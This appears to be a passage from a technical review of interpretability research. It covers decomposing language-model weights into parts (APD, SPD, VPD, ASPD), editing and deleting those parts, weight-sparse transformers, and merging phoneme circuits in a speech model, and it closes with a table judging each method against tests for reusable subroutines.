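The attention heads still worked normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism for agreement. The test sentences also followed fixed templates. The neuron circuits Li and Subramani found for more varied tasks recurred little from one example to the next, so a compact circuit for one template may not be a subroutine for the whole skill.

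### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons and features are places where a network holds the results of its computations. Parameter decomposition divides the weights that perform them, which is where theory suggests that overlapping circuits could be separate. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It takes a trained network with parameters θ and writes them as a sum,

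θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each part P has the same shape as the whole network. Among the many possible sums, APD looks for one with two further properties. As few parts as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any input, and each part should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.)

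For each input, APD estimates every part's importance from gradients, keeps the k most important parts and trains them to match the original output. It recovered the expected parts in three toy networks. One stores more features than it has dimensions, another has mechanisms spread over two or more layers, and the third is the 50-neuron network trained on 100 functions, for which APD found one part per function. Because of the flaw that Bhagat and colleagues later found in the 100-function task, that result is weaker evidence that APD can separate real computation in superposition.

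APD doesn't scale well, since every part takes as much memory as the whole network. It also works only for a narrow range of k, which researchers wouldn't know in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Part c reads direction v_c and writes direction u_c, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. A small auxiliary network predicts each part's importance, g, on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training then multiplies the part by

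m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An indispensable part always stays fully on, and a removable one can end up anywhere between off and on. The network must still give its original output, while a penalty pushes all the importances towards 0.

Random strengths keep training from marking parts as unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both completely changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. With the first at 90% strength and the second at 20%, the logit rises by 2.1, so training has to mark them as important. The method recovered the known parts in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones.

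Local loss landscape decomposition, a related method, divides up gradients instead of weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as looking for directions in parameter space that reconstruct each example's gradient, with only a few directions active at a time.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, replaces some of the random strengths with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. If 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards, the typical total error at random strengths is about 0.3. Adversarial strengths that keep the upward half and remove the rest cause an error of 5.

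VPD split the model's 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 9,972 parts with any measurable use. The model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%, for each token. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. With only the parts marked as important for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore misses a good deal of what the model learned.

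Many parts have recognisable roles, and the attention parts usually span several heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens in most of the heads that attend to them. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention. A circuit with whole heads as its nodes would split this operation across several nodes, each of which also performs other operations.

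Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for circuits among the parts, using the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found one circuit that had to give the right answer only when all the other parts were switched off, and another that also had to give it when the other parts' strengths were set at random and when they were chosen adversarially.

| Circuit | Probability of "her", other parts off | Probability of "her", other parts set adversarially |
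|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to understand. Four pass the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. But they outperform the whole model only because everything that favours other continuations is switched off. The larger circuit also includes parts that suppress those continuations. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit for the indirect-object task probably worked in isolation for a similar reason, and Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking.

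Even the whole decomposition has limited resistance to adversarial strengths. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an adversary can always add up small amounts of noise from inactive circuits, but they expect that better training could make the decomposition much more resistant.

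They also edited by hand a part that was active almost only after the first character of an emoticon such as ":)". They changed its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had deliberately chosen an easy case. A conventional small weight update trained on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects than the hand edit, while one trained on only 10 examples had more side effects on general text.

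### Larger models, one matrix at a time

VPD learns from the model's final output, which becomes harder as models get deeper. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces ASPD, which trains on the output of a single matrix instead. ASPD also learns sparse features for the model's activations, and switches on each rank-one part of the weights only when its matching feature is active. The paper tests ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B.

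The interpretability of the parts found by ASPD and VPD was tested by giving a language model five pieces of text, four that activated a given part and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the model succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's parts and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than chance. In GPT-2 small, ASPD found weight parts for duplicate-token detection, induction, S-inhibition and name moving without using any labels from the known circuit. These parts are smaller than whole attention heads, so they could be used to separate what a head does for one task from what it does for others.

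Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and that unused parts can be removed in any combination, because enforcing these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Like a transcoder, their parts approximate what the matrix does on typical inputs, and they treat the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition. Their method therefore gains scale and readability but gives a weaker guarantee that the parts belong to the original network.

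### Isolating one skill

One way to isolate an ability in a general model is to prune everything else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that skills are nonlocal, meaning they are spread over the model's components in a way that prevents pruning from precisely separating wanted skills from unwanted ones. Even so, its tentative results suggest that pruning is a better way to make a small specialised network than training one from scratch or training it to imitate the larger model.

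Dividing the weights into parts gives more control. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapted VPD to find only the parts that process chosen inputs. One large catch-all part contains the rest of the weights. It stays fully on for ordinary text, but an adversary can remove any amount of it on the chosen inputs, so the small parts must process those inputs without relying on it.

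They applied this to CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language tested. They couldn't remove CSS alone by deleting all 1,638 parts, because many of them are also used for other languages. Instead, they chose parts that were rarely active elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such a part worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on the other languages unchanged.

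Vigouroux and Sharkey had cleaner results with two memorised Python phrases, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a 12-layer model. Their method found 248 parts involved in completing one or both phrases. Deleting the parts specific to one phrase stopped the model from completing it and barely changed predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). When they decomposed the two prompts without also training on ordinary text, the parts still reproduced both completions, but deleting any of them had heavy side effects. Parts that reproduce the correct behaviour on the target inputs are therefore not necessarily safe to remove.

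Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts. The model then completed "numpy as" with "pd" and "pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other tokens barely changed, including where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Training the decomposition had never required the parts to work when swapped. They tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are easy cases. If a model has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may find only some of them and leave the others in the catch-all part.

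### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

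They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or single channels of the attention heads or residual stream) that still did well when all other nodes were fixed at their averages. Each edge in a circuit is one nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance on its task.

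The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but this task uses only 9 of them, so even here these components are not completely isolated. A circuit for counting nested brackets uses six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

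Gao and colleagues contrast these circuits with attribution graphs, in which the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately. They hope researchers will eventually be able to read a sparse model's circuits directly from its weights, but they found all of their own by pruning the model for particular tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A single weight may still belong to several circuits.

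The drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the most capable models.

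One could also assign neurons to modules before training and penalise only the weights that connect different modules. This penalty can be easy to evade. With ReLU neurons, dividing a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the output unchanged. If the incoming weights come from another module, this rescaling sharply reduces the penalty on them, but the modules exchange as much information as before. A limit on the number of nonzero weights, like the one Gao and colleagues use, can't be evaded by rescaling. But neither method ensures that a module with few outside connections performs only one task.

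### Merging phoneme circuits

If circuits were subroutines, engineers could combine them to do new tasks. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tried this in *CircuitTree* with HuBERT, a speech model. They pruned it into 39 circuits that each detect one phoneme (a basic speech sound), 15 for vowels and 24 for consonants. Each circuit is a pair of masks, one selecting weights and the other connections between components. They then merged the circuits and used them to transcribe syllables such as "ba" or "ab".

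Taking the union of two circuits worked badly, for two reasons. Some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the larger circuit dominates. And a weight that helps one circuit can harm another. To address the first problem, Wei and colleagues scale the masks. If one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and another keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so they multiply the first mask by 3 and divide the second by 3. To address the second, they go through the matrices one at a time and merge the circuits' masks only if no circuit's score on its own phoneme falls by more than 0.02.

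One method merges many circuits by joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on. A tree records which groups have successfully shared each matrix, so if a later merger fails, the smaller groups keep what they already share. On 15 vowels, the merged circuits were 81.8% accurate, compared with 82.3% for separate circuits and 86.4% for the full model. Adding one circuit at a time gave 77.9%.

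Accuracy on whole syllables was 64.8% with merged circuits and 66.0% with separate ones. For 99.5% of the matrices, at least some phonemes share a mask, but all phonemes share one for only 30.3%. The 99.5% figure exaggerates how far the circuits have merged, because different phonemes can still use different versions of most matrices. Merging the vowel circuits reduced the share of weights in use only from 1.13% to 1.10%.

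None of the 39 circuits could transcribe a syllable on its own, so the combined system has a new ability. But much of the combining happens outside the network. A separate circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, other circuits identify the two sounds, and the system puts the results into a template. The merged circuits run in parallel and never use one another's output.

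### The methods on the five tests

No method passes all five tests for a subroutine. The table gives the best result for each test and its main limitation.

| Test | Best result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal harms only its own job | Deleting weight parts erased "np" and "pd" with little effect on other text | Many of the CSS parts also serve other languages |
| Works alone | Small circuits in sparse models do their tasks with all other nodes at their averages | The six-part pronoun circuit shows that success in isolation can mislead |
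| Reusable through a stable interface | Weight parts still worked after exchanging output directions | Vigouroux and Sharkey tried two pairs, both for memorised phrases |
| Combines predictably | Most weight parts tolerate random changes to unused parts | Adversarial changes break the decomposition, and simple unions of phoneme circuits fail |
| Unique division | VPD finds about the same number of parts however many it may use | Separate runs find only partly similar parts |

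The last test, whether the parts reflect the model rather than the method, is the hardest to judge. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the transcoders used nearly all of them, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 parts whether its limit was half the original or four times it, which suggests that the number of parts reflects something in the model. But when they ran VPD again from a different random start, the best matches between the two sets of parts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. That is far above chance but too low to count as finding the same parts twice. Vigouroux and Sharkey got much closer agreement when they decomposed only the numpy and pandas prompts.

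The methods also differ in whether they find separability in an ordinary network or impose it. Arora and colleagues selected neurons that were already in the model. A transcoder is a new network, trained to have sparse features whether or not the original does. VPD works with the original weights, but its objective favors a division with few active parts, which partly explains why so few are active per token. Exchanging the two completions is better evidence that the parts were there beforehand.

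Weight-sparse training clearly makes circuits more separable, since ordinary models of equal ability had circuits 16 times larger. But some of the mechanisms may occur in both kinds of model. The sparse model's bracket circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake.

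They also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, using linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This is weaker evidence because training had pushed the two models to match, but it suggests that an ordinary model can contain a usable version of a signal that is much easier to isolate in a sparse one.
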